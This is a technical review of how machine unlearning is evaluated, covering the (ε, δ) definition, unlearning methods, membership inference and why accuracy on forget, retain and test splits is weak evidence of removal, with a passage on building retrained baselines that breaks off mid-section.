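# Judging whether a model has unlearned its data: the limits of split accuracy and the audits that can replace it

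## What unlearning promises and how it is usually scored

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining from scratch. Much of the demand comes from privacy law. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on several grounds, including when they have withdrawn consent and there is no other legal basis for processing the data. The European Data Protection Board's review, *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), lists erasure among the data protection rights that people exercise most often.

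Deleting a photograph from a database doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. Removing the photograph's effect on the model is harder than deleting the file, because training mixes the examples together. A neural network uses its weights to turn an input into an answer, and even a small image network has millions of them. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which lowers the error on a handful of examples. By the end, every weight reflects a great many examples, and no group of weights corresponds to one person.

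Most learning in a useful model is generalisation, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), but models also memorise a portion of their training data almost exactly. The paper distinguishes removal, which targets the influence of data on a model's weights, from suppression, which keeps a model from producing certain outputs. Saying that someone's data has gone from a model is a claim about removal, but a filter on the outputs can suppress an answer without changing the weights.

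### The data and the three models

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The competition used a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into ten age groups. In its scenario, some users whose photographs were used for training ask for deletion. The classifier is a ResNet-18, a standard image network of modest size. After 30 passes over the training photographs, it correctly classified 98.98% of them and 96.43% of photographs outside the training data.

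The withdrawing users' photographs form the forget set, the training examples whose influence must be removed. The retain set is the rest of the training data, and the test set consists of examples not used in training. In the competition, the forget set made up about 2% of the training data, and the organisers placed each person entirely in either the forget set or the retain set. Otherwise, a model could keep learning a withdrawn user's face from photographs in the retain set.

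Write D for the full training data, S for the forget set, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning method. Three models then matter:

- The original model, θᵒ = A(D), comes from training on the forget set and the retain set together.
- The retrained model, θʳ = A(D∖S), comes from training from scratch on the retain set alone.
- The unlearned model, θᵘ = U(θᵒ, S, D), is the original model after an unlearning method has changed its weights.

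The standard of comparison is the retrained model, which the provider would have had if the withdrawn users had never taken part. It still gets 85.6% of the forget set right, even though it was never trained on those faces, because they resemble other faces of the same age. A correct answer on a withdrawn user's photograph therefore doesn't show, by itself, that the user's data influenced the model.

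Providers could retrain the model after every request, and for a small classifier they probably should. For large models, or a steady stream of requests, retraining takes too much compute. Unlearning only makes sense if it is much faster, so the competition's organisers cut off any method that needed more than roughly a fifth of the retraining time.

### The goal as two distributions

Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in small batches in a random order. A random seed controls both, so retraining on the same photographs with a new seed gives slightly different weights. An unlearning method therefore has no single retrained model to match, and even two retrained models would fail a weight-by-weight comparison with each other.

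Judging unlearning requires comparing two distributions of models, each produced with many random seeds. One comes from retraining without the data to be forgotten, and the other from training on all the data and then unlearning. Unlearning has worked to the extent that nobody, given a single model, can tell which distribution it came from.

Triantafillou and colleagues make this precise with a definition modelled on differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much one person's record can change the result of a computation. For a given D, S and A, the method U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if both of these inequalities hold for every set R of possible models:

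Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

R can be the set of models with any property, such as "more than 99% confident of the right age group for this withdrawn user". The probability that retraining produces a model in R is at most e^ε times the probability that unlearning does, plus a small allowance δ, and the same limit applies in the other direction. The allowance covers rare outcomes whose probabilities differ by more than that factor. If ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities are equal. An ε of 0.7 permits a factor of about two, and an ε of 3 a factor of about twenty. For example, if 5% of retrained models are more than 99% confident about the user's photograph, then with an ε of 0.7 and a negligible δ, at most about 10% of unlearned models can be.

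Both inequalities are necessary. Suppose a method tosses a coin and returns either a properly retrained model or the original model, unchanged. It satisfies the upper inequality with ε = 0.7, because it produces any given outcome at least half as often as retraining does. It fails the lower one badly, because half the time it returns a model that retains everything the original learned about the withdrawn users, and retraining would almost never produce such a model.

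The definition also holds D and S fixed, which makes it weaker than the definitions that inspired it. A small ε for one group of withdrawing users does not guarantee a small ε for the next.

### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

Exact unlearning means ε = δ = 0. For deep networks, the only known way to achieve it is to retrain the model, or parts of it, from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues presented a way to retrain only parts, called SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated). It divides the training data into disjoint shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between them. Each model trains on its shard slice by slice, and the provider saves the weights before adding each new slice. When the system is used, it combines the models' answers into one. To delete an example, the provider goes back to the weights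 saved before that example's slice was added and retrains only that shard's model from there. This saves less computation when the deletion requests are spread over more shards. If the withdrawing users of the age classifier have photographs in every shard, the provider has to retrain every model, which in the worst case takes as much computation as ordinary retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues add that such combined models may be less accurate than other designs.

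Approximate unlearning edits the original model directly, usually without proof of removal. It has some ε and δ, but nobody knows them in advance, so it needs an audit.

Certified unlearning comes with a proof that the output is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained without the forget set. In *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found such proofs for linear models and for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, but none that covered deep networks in general. They class certified methods as approximate because the result only resembles a retrained model. For an auditor, whether a proof exists and whether its assumptions fit the model matter more than that label.

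The methods that come up most often are these:

- Fine-tuning on the retain set continues ordinary training without the forget set. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose what their current training no longer rehearses.
- Gradient ascent on the forget set runs training backwards, so that each step raises the error on the forget examples. A variant called NegGrad+ lowers the error on the retain set at the same time.
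- Random relabelling gives each forget example a random label and trains the model on those labels, often with some fine-tuning on the retain set to repair the damage.
- SCRUB (SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound) trains a copy of the original model to agree with the original's outputs on the retain set and to depart from them on the forget set.
- Sparsity-based unlearning drives many weights to zero, either by pruning the network before unlearning or by adding a penalty on the size of the weights during fine-tuning.
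- Hessian-based updates, which include influence unlearning, use the curvature of the loss to estimate how far the weights would have shifted without the forget set, and then apply that shift. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.
- Noisy certified methods add random noise to the weights or to the update steps, enough to drown the remaining difference from a retrained model. The proof ties the amount of noise to ε and δ.

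Practical methods often combine these ingredients. Most competition entries first erased information, for instance by resetting some layers to random values, and then repaired the model on the retain set.

### Membership inference and the usual results table

A membership inference attack is a test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. It works because models tend to be more confident on their training examples than on new ones. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, describe it as a function that takes the model's output for an example and returns 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. Attackers can learn how outputs for members and non-members differ by training shadow models on data they choose. After unlearning, the attack tries to distinguish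 the forget set from examples not used in training, and if removal is complete, it should do no better than random guessing. A population attack applies one decision rule to every example, while a per-example attack builds a separate rule for each and takes more computation.

Researchers commonly report the result of a simple population attack alongside three accuracies and a running time. Liu and colleagues give the following figures for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a random 20% of the training examples as the forget set. They pruned the network before applying each unlearning method. Their own method, ConMU, adds noise to the forget images and then fine-tunes the model on selected data.

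| Model | Test accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Membership score (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 79.99 | 80.46 | 91.47 | 19.62 | 933.51 |
| Fine-tuning | 84.71 | 84.13 | 90.96 | 15.42 | 475.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.61 | 66.74 | 66.15 | 34.15 | 28.15 |
| Influence unlearning | 41.63 | 41.62 | 41.21 | 57.61 | 33.69 |
| ConMU | 78.83 | 81.22 | 81.75 | 18.93 | 59.59 |

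Higher test accuracy is better, but for forget accuracy, retain accuracy and the membership score, Liu and colleagues count the result closest to the retrained model's as the best. By these measures fine-tuning does fairly well, but it takes half as long as retraining. Gradient ascent finishes in 28 seconds but lowers test accuracy by about 15 points. The membership column adds less information than it seems to, because in every row it is within one percentage point of 100 minus the forget accuracy.

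These figures don't include the original model. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) does include it, in a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 with a 10% forget set. The original model gets 100% of the forget set right and the retrained model 94.28%, so training on the forget set raises accuracy on it by less than six points. The paper's membership score is an AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random forget example above a random non-member. It is 59.5% for the original model and 50.2% for the retrained one, where 50% is guessing.

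Papers use opposite conventions for the membership score, which can confuse readers. In *OFMU* (2025), the score measures resistance to the attack, so higher is better, while in *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025), lower is better. Papers also differ in how they report running time. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) gives elapsed time, excluding the original model's training, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) gives the ratio to retraining time.

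### Low forget accuracy or matching forget accuracy

The disagreement about forget accuracy itself is more serious. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) and *OFMU* treat lower forget accuracy as better forgetting. *Learning with Unlearning* instead uses the accuracy gap as its main measure, which is the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* also scores a method by how closely it approaches the retrained model. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* describes low forget accuracy as success but ranks methods by their average distance from retraining.

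The choice can reverse a ranking. If lower is better, influence unlearning ranks first in the table above with 41.62%, although the resulting model is wrong more than half the time on everything, including the data it was supposed to keep.

When the forget set is an entire class, the two targets largely coincide. In *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025), the ideal forget accuracy is zero, and the retrained model also scores zero because it was trained on no examples of the class. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) also works with class removal when it calls for a substantial fall in forget accuracy. Treating low forget accuracy as success makes sense for class removal, but the practice seems to have spread to settings where the reasoning doesn't apply.

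For individuals scattered through the data, the (ε, δ) definition requires the unlearned model to match the retrained one, not to do as badly as possible on the forget set. The retrained age classifier gets 85.6% of the withdrawn users' photographs right, while the fine-tuned model gets 93.6%, an accuracy gap of eight points. A method that pushed accuracy down to 20% would open a gap of more than 65 points in the other direction. Anyone could then identify the withdrawn users from the model's unusually poor performance on them, a problem called over-unlearning. Mirlach and colleagues object to degradation as a goal for much the same reason, arguing that a model that has become worse on the forget set does not necessarily behave like one that never trained on it. Even a gap of zero is weak evidence of unlearning, since two models can have the same average accuracy and still treat individual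 photographs very differently.

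## What accuracy on the three splits can and cannot show

Most papers on approximate unlearning judge a method by how far its accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets differs from a retrained model's, according to *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025). In April 2026, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* still described accuracy-based measures as the most widely used. These accuracies are easy to compute, since each takes a single pass over the data, but they are weak evidence of removal for several reasons, and fixing one problem does not fix the others.

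### The right forget accuracy depends on the task

In *MUBox* (2025), Li, Thuraisingham and Wei compared 23 unlearning methods, mostly on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In one scenario, the forget set was 1,000 training images from all ten classes. The original model classified every one correctly, and a model retrained without them still got 90.1% right. When all 1,000 images came from a single class, the retrained model got 93.4% right. The retrained model's test accuracy was about 93% in both scenarios.

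CIFAR-100 is a harder benchmark than CIFAR-10, with a hundred classes and fewer images of each. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh et al., 2024) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 had a forget accuracy of 98% originally and 55% when retrained. A forget accuracy of 55% would therefore match retraining on CIFAR-100 but would be a sign of heavy damage on CIFAR-10. Interpreting the number requires knowing what a retrained model scores on the same examples.

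If the forget set is a random sample, a retrained model's accuracy on it should be close to its test accuracy, because the model was trained on neither set. In *Deep Unlearn* both are 55%. Test accuracy can then serve as an easily measured target for forget-set accuracy, but it is a poor target when the forgotten examples are unusual. In the NeurIPS competition, the original age classifier got 96.43% of photographs outside the training data right, but the retrained one got only 85.6% of the withdrawn users' photographs right. An auditor who used the higher figure would have set the target almost 11 points too high.

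Sometimes a single definition gives conflicting targets. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes successful unlearning as minimising forget accuracy, ideally to the level of a model that never trained on the data. It then describes that level as either random guessing or normal performance on unseen data, which on CIFAR-10 are 10% and about 90%.

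Treating lower accuracy on the forget set as better rewards broken models. One of the methods in *MUBox*, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), scales down the weights that carry the most information about the forget set. Li and colleagues used it to forget 1,000 of the 5,000 training images in one class. Accuracy on those images fell to 0%, against 93.4% for the retrained model. Test accuracy was nearly 11 points lower than the retrained model's, which is about what a ten-class model would lose if it stopped recognising one class altogether.

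Some papers use "accuracy gap" for a different score, the difference between the unlearned model's accuracy on the retain set and its accuracy on the forget set. This difference has no correct size in general. For the retrained models above, it is about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 45 points on CIFAR-100. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) describe the intuition that a model with a large difference has remembered one set and forgotten the other, but they argue against scores of this kind. They propose asking whether an adversary can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. In their tests on CIFAR-10, an adversary could do so for every method they tried.

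### Accuracy leaves out confidence

A classifier gives each class a probability and answers with the most probable one. Its accuracy on a dataset D is

Acc(D, θ) = (1/|D|) · Σ [f(x; θ) = y]

where the sum runs over the examples in D, and the bracket is 1 if the answer f(x; θ) matches the label y and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the original model gives a withdrawn user's correct age group a probability of 99.9%, and a retrained model gives it 55%. Both answers count as 1. An unlearning method that left the probability at 99.9% would also score 1, although membership inference attacks rely on exactly this kind of difference.

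Two methods in *MUBox* show how misleading this can be. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set. SalUn, short for Saliency Unlearning, trains it on random labels for the forget set and concentrates the changes in the weights most relevant to those examples. When the forget set came from a single class, both methods left forget accuracy at about 100%, as it had been before unlearning. Li and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack based on the probability of the correct class and recorded how many forgotten images it classified as unseen:

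| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Forgotten images classified as unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Retrained | 93.4 | 13.7 |
| Bad Teacher | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SalUn | 100.0 | 99.3 |

Models unlearned with Bad Teacher and SalUn were 6.6 points more accurate than the retrained model, which suggests that they had forgotten too little. The attack suggests over-unlearning instead. The models still answered correctly, but apparently with so little confidence that the forgotten images stood out.

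A model can also misclassify an example and still score the right label as plausible. Conformal prediction shows this by returning a set of labels instead of one. It uses held-out examples to choose the cut-off for inclusion, so that the set contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applied the method to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a random 10% or 50% of the training data as the forget set. In every setting, more than 30% of the misclassified forget examples still had the right label in their sets. *Conformal Unlearning* (2025) found a similar pattern even where accuracy on the forgotten data had fallen by more than 40%, and concluded that the model keeps substantial knowledge of that data.

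That conclusion goes too far, because both papers found the pattern in retrained models as well, and those models have no information about the forgotten examples except what they learned from similar ones. The results do show that a wrong answer is poor evidence of forgetting. To show that an unlearned model retains information about those examples, an auditor would have to find that its sets include the right label more often than the retrained model's do.

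Recent papers add measures that capture more than accuracy does. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats forget accuracy only as a measure of answer suppression, and also compares the full predictions of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget examples. *Learning with Unlearning* supplements the accuracy gap with a relearning test, which trains a copy of the unlearned model on the forget set for five passes and compares how quickly its accuracy recovers with how quickly a retrained model's does. Tests of a model's outputs may still miss information it retains. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that information about the forget set can remain recoverable from a model's internal representations even when the model has low forget accuracy, has high retain accuracy and resists an output-based membership attack.

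### An average hides which examples changed

Suppose a forget set has 1,000 examples, and the retrained and unlearned models each get 860 right. The retrained model gets 100 right that the unlearned model gets wrong, and the unlearned model gets another 100 right that the retrained model gets wrong.

| | Retrained model right | Retrained model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model right | 760 | 100 | 860 |
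| Unlearned model wrong | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The accuracy gap is zero, yet the models differ in correctness on 200 examples, a fifth of the forget set.

In general, let b be the number of examples that only the unlearned model gets right, c the number that only the retrained model gets right, and n the size of the forget set. Then

accuracy gap = |b − c| / n

disagreement = (b + c) / n

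Examples that only the first model gets right offset examples that only the second gets right when we compare accuracy, but both kinds count toward the disagreement. The accuracy gap therefore can't exceed the disagreement, and a gap of eight points means the models differ on at least 8% of the examples. If both models score 86%, the gap is zero, but they could differ on anywhere from none of the examples to 28% of them, the maximum being reached if they never get the same example wrong.

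The cancellation matters to the people whose photographs were used, because the average can hide two problems that do not make up for each other. The unlearning method may have failed to remove what the original model memorised about the 100 photographs that only the unlearned model gets right. Where only the retrained model is right, the method may have made the unlearned model worse on those users' faces.

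Two retrained models with different random seeds also disagree with each other, so some disagreement between an unlearned model and a retrained one is not the unlearning method's fault. A disagreement on 200 of the 1,000 examples is unremarkable if retrained models typically differ on 180, but it is strong evidence that the unlearned model behaves differently if they typically differ on 50. It is better to use many seeds and compare how often each kind of model gets a particular photograph right. Triantafillou and colleagues measured each example separately for this reason, after finding that two methods with similar overall results could behave very differently on many individual photographs.

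Some evidence suggests that forgetting is uneven. Cadet and colleagues applied 18 unlearning methods to ten original models trained with different seeds and ran a simple membership inference attack on the results. On CIFAR-100, the attack correctly identified some images as part of the forget set in all ten runs for 13 of the 18 methods. Part of this has nothing to do with memory, though. The same attack also picked out 10% of the forget set in all ten retrained models, which had never seen those images, probably because they are easy for any model to classify.

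### Tuning towards the target

Unlearning methods have settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and the results depend heavily on them. To give every method a fair chance, Cadet and colleagues ran three searches of 100 trials each for every method. Each search looked for the settings that minimised

L = ⅓·|RAᵘ − RAʳ| + ⅓·|FAᵘ − FAʳ| + ⅓·|VAᵘ − VAʳ| + |2M − 1|

Here RA, FA and VA are the accuracies on the retain set, the forget set and a separate validation set. The superscripts u and r stand for the unlearned and retrained models. M is the accuracy of a simple membership inference attack, so the last term is zero when the attack does no better than guessing.

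Choosing settings to close the accuracy gap with the retrained model is a reasonable way to compare methods at their best, but a small gap is then no longer independent evidence that a method works. With settings chosen this way on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning and random relabelling both reached a forget accuracy of 55%, the same as the retrained model, and a competition entry called Forget-Contrast-Strengthen reached 54%. Fine-tuning doesn't use the forget set, and in the NeurIPS competition it missed the retrained model's accuracy by eight points. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but the search for settings probably accounts for part of the improvement.

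The search also requires the retrained model's accuracies, and a provider who already has a retrained model could use that instead. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 ran about five times as fast as retraining, so 300 trials would take as long as 58 retrainings. Settings found on one forget set might carry over to later requests, which would spread the search time across them, but the provider would need to check the gap again on the new data.

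Even without a search, a provider can reach the target by stopping gradient ascent at the right step. Gradient ascent lowers forget accuracy from near 100% towards zero in small steps, passing 86% on the way. If the provider measures accuracy after every step and stops there, the gap will be close to zero regardless of how much the forget data still influences the weights.

A provider can close the accuracy gap without unlearning anything. Suppose the original model gets all 1,000 forget examples right, and a retrained model gets 86% of them right. The provider adds a filter that returns a wrong answer for 140 of the examples, chosen at random. Forget accuracy falls to 86% and the accuracy gap to zero, but the weights have not changed. The filtered and retrained models would still differ in correctness on about 240 examples, which the gap does not measure.

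### The 2023 competition and the 2026 audit

The best-known test of the accuracy gap comes from the 2023 NeurIPS competition. In their 2024 analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues called the gap arguably the most common measure in the literature and compared it with their own forgetting score, which combines estimates of ε for the individual forget examples. The two measures agreed on simple fine-tuning, which had a gap of eight points (93.6% against 85.6% for retraining) and the worst forgetting score of all the methods. But several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores, and the researchers concluded that the gap is not a good proxy for unlearning in the (ε, δ) sense.

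The comparison used one dataset of faces, and the competition entrants had designed their methods to do well on the forgetting score, which may explain why some entries beat older methods. It doesn't explain the main finding, that the same accuracy gap can occur with either a good or a bad forgetting score.

Newer evidence points the same way. In July 2026, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, published an audit that tries to work out from the unlearned model which examples had been in the forget set, and converts its success into a lower bound on ε. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and set aside 4,500 randomly chosen images, 10% of the training data, as candidates for forgetting. These are the results for four methods without a valid guarantee for this kind of network:

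| Method | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 81.5 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 79.5 |
| Interleaved ascent and descent | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.54 | about 100 |
| Hessian-based update | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 142.5 |

By the usual standards, someone might call the methods in the first three rows nearly successful. Their accuracy on the retain set is above 90%, and their accuracy on the forget set is only five or six points higher than on the test set. Sarmasarkar and colleagues don't report a retrained model's accuracy, so the exact gap from retraining is unknown, but for a random forget set it should be close to that difference.

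The lower bounds on ε are evidence against that. An ε of 10 already lets the probabilities of an outcome differ by a factor of about 22,000, so a value near 80 amounts to no guarantee. The bounds hold with 95% confidence, but they apply to a whole group of forgotten images at once, and small leaks from thousands of images add up. So they don't estimate the risk to one person, and they aren't comparable with the per-example values from the competition. The auditor also knows the network's initial weights and the order of the training data, which an outsider usually wouldn't.

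In a second experiment from the same audit, Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays and then had it forget the lines of some speaking roles. In nearly every setting, accuracy was about 0.56 on both the retain and forget sets and 0.53 on the test set. The lower bound on ε ranged from 0.17 for gradient ascent to 16.06 for fine-tuning, but the accuracies showed no difference between the two methods. The low bound for gradient ascent doesn't prove that it worked, since a lower bound only shows how much leakage this audit found.

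Very low forget accuracy is no more reliable as evidence of unlearning. When the CIFAR-100 forget and retain sets came from largely different classes, forget accuracy fell to about 3%, but the lower bounds for fine-tuning and gradient ascent were 84 and 86, slightly higher than with the random split.

### What the three numbers are good for

Retain and test accuracy measure whether the model is still useful, and an audit needs them for that. The competition combined them with its forgetting score F as follows:

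final score = F × (retain accuracy of unlearned / retrained) × (test accuracy of unlearned / retrained)

A method that damages the model loses points even if it forgets well. The entry with the best forgetting score pruned 99% of the network's weights and lost the most points from this adjustment.

The Hessian-based update in the 2026 audit shows why forgetting measures need this check. The method adds random noise to the weights as its last step. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried three noise levels and measured the effect:

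| Standard deviation of the noise | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 142.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 28.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

With ten times as much noise, the audit found almost no leakage, but the model was wrong about four times out of five. An auditor looking only at ε would have preferred this model. Comparing forget accuracy with retain accuracy again reveals little, because the difference in the table was one or two points at every noise level while the bound fell from 142.5 to 0.20.

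Forget accuracy can catch gross failure. When Li and colleagues drew the forget set from all ten classes of CIFAR-10, six methods, including SCRUB and a sparsity-based one, left forget accuracy at 100%, compared with 90.1% for the retrained model. Their retain accuracy was also 100%, and their test accuracy was close to the retrained model's or slightly above it. Judged by retain and test accuracy alone, the results would have looked excellent, even though the methods had barely changed the model's performance on the data they were supposed to remove. Li and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper, so better tuning might have helped.

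Under the (ε, δ) definition, a large gap in forget accuracy between unlearned and retrained models is stronger evidence than a small one. The models that get more than 95% of the forget set right form one of the sets R in the definition. If almost all unlearned models are in this set and almost no retrained models are, ε must be large, and the claim of unlearning fails. If both kinds of model are in it equally often, the unlearned models have passed only one of the very many tests that the definition requires. A difference in forget accuracy that is larger than the normal variation between seeds can therefore refute a claim of removal, but similar accuracy can't establish one.

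### When the aim is to correct behaviour

People also use unlearning to repair models, and accuracy is arguably the right measure for that purpose. Suppose a contractor labeled 500 of the age classifier's training photographs with the wrong age group. If the model's answers are right after unlearning, the provider has no reason to care whether some trace of those photographs survives in the weights. Triantafillou and colleagues allow for this when they note that other applications of unlearning may call for different measures of success.

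The objection is correct for this purpose, and it reverses one of the arguments above. The forget set now consists of photographs with wrong labels. A model that never trained on them would usually disagree with those labels, so a provider should hope for low accuracy against the wrong labels, while accuracy against the corrected labels should rise. A retrained model is still a helpful reference, but matching it is no longer the goal, because a repaired model that gives more correct answers than the retrained one is better.

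However, accuracy has to be measured on the behaviour that needs correcting. If the wrong labels mainly affected photographs of people over 70, a test set with few such photographs could show excellent accuracy while the errors continue. Deliberate poisoning is a harder case. An attacker can plant training examples that teach the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a small pattern, called a trigger. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so accuracy on them can be high both before and after a failed repair. The provider has to test images with the trigger added. *MUBox* treats removing poisoned data as a separate scenario, and Li and colleagues found that the success of existing methods depended strongly on the type of attack.

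A successful repair also doesn't support a privacy claim. If one of the mislabelled photographs belongs to a user who later asks for erasure, the provider can't use the corrected answers to prove that the photograph's influence is gone. The model may now give the right age group for that user, but its confidence may still reveal that the photograph was in the training data.

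## Setting up the retrained model and a fair comparison

A retrained model is a useful standard only if the auditor builds it carefully. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the forget set.
2. Confirm that the original model learned it.
3. Remove copies of the forget examples from the retain set.
4. Retrain on the retain set with the original recipe, using several random seeds.
5. Compare the unlearned models with the retrained ones, and the retrained ones with each other.

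Auditors need at least one retrained model to confirm that the original model learned the forget set. The retrained model should match the original in network design, learning rate, number of passes over the data and everything else except the forget set. If it gets fewer passes than the original, some of the difference between the two comes from the shorter training. Auditors should run the retraining themselves or watch it happen, since a provider can forge training records.

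### Choosing the forget set

Researchers who evaluate an unlearning method before any deletion requests arrive must choose training examples to stand in for those requests, and many choose them at random. Wichert and Sikdar (2024), in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, found that with a random forget set the unlearned model was nearly always similar to the original. A good score therefore couldn't show whether a method had unlearned the data or copied the original weights. When they chose examples with a large influence on the model, the unlearned models deviated significantly from the retrained ones, and larger forget sets had a similar effect.

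Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, traced much of the difficulty to memorisation. They used this score for a training example i:

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on D gets i right] − Pr[a model trained on D without i gets i right]

Suppose 98% of models trained on a photograph get it right, and 95% of models trained without it do too. The score is 0.03, and an unlearning method has almost nothing to change. If only 20% of the models trained without the photograph get it right, the score is 0.78, and the method has a lot to change.

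Zhao and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images by this score and made forget sets from the 3,000 least memorised images, the 3,000 most memorised, and 3,000 in between. They graded each method with a measure called tug-of-war:

ToW = (1 − |ΔF|) · (1 − |ΔR|) · (1 − |ΔT|)

Here ΔF, ΔR and ΔT are the differences between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, so a perfect match scores 1. Most methods scored worse as memorisation rose. The original model, with no unlearning, scored well on the least memorised images and very badly on the most memorised. Random relabelling and SalUn showed the opposite pattern. They sharply reduce accuracy on the forget set, which matches the retrained model only when it also does badly there. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored best on the set with medium memorisation and SalUn on the most memorised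 set.

The vast majority of training examples have low memorisation scores, so a random forget set consists mostly of examples that barely need unlearning. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhao and colleagues combined 1,000 images from each of three memorisation levels into one forget set. A procedure that skipped the 1,000 least memorised images had a ToW score of 0.965, higher than any single method applied to all 3,000. Skipping those images may be sensible engineering, but the score is weak support for a privacy claim because ToW only measures whether the model's answers are right.

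The other source of difficulty is entanglement, the extent to which the original model represents the forget and retain sets in the same way. Zhao and colleagues measured it from the activations just before the network's final layer:

entanglement = (variance within the retain set + variance within the forget set) / (average squared distance of the two sets' means from the overall mean)

All the methods did worse when entanglement was high, and the relabelling methods declined most. If a forget image and a retain image have nearly the same representation, teaching the model a wrong label for one tends to make it misclassify the other.

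*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) agrees that memorised examples are harder to unlearn, and found that each method's effectiveness varied with the level of memorisation. But *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) reports that in a small two-layer network, more memorisation made the error on the forget set rise faster during unlearning, which it treats as easier forgetting. The two findings may be compatible, because a fast rise in error doesn't mean the model ends up close to a retrained one, and ToW penalises a method that raises this error past the retrained model's.

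*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) notes that earlier studies of entanglement changed the data or the unlearning method while using the same model, which left other explanations open. Its experiments hold the data and method fixed and vary how the original model is trained, although that can change more than entanglement. In language models, the effect of entanglement seems to depend on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that facts with many connections to other facts were easier to recall before unlearning. They were still somewhat easier to recall after a method that overrides the model's answers, but gradient ascent reversed the relationship.

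Some researchers now try to predict how difficult data will be to unlearn. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) scores examples using the model's circuits, the internal pathways that produce its answers. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) compared an easy forget set with a hard one and found that the error rose higher for the hard set along paths between different settings of the weights.

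Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) list random forget sets as a pitfall of current evaluations. A reasonable minimum is to test one random forget set and one highly memorised one. Computing exact memorisation scores requires training many models, but Zhao and colleagues found that a substitute based on the model's confidence gave similar results with less compute.

### Checking the data, the scorer and the code

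In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel set three conditions that an experiment must meet before anyone interprets its scores. They fine-tuned each of their vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 of which formed the forget set. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights, here about 0.1% of the total. Their retrained model is therefore the same base model with new added weights trained on the other 900 questions.

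The first condition concerns the data. The original model must score at least 15 percentage points higher than the retrained model on the forget set, their retain accuracies must be within three points of each other, and no forget question may have a copy in the retain set. MLLMU-Bench, a dataset of fictitious people, failed because the original model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the retrained model 6.2%, a gap of 12.7 points. With so little to forget, differences between methods would be about as large as the sampling error.

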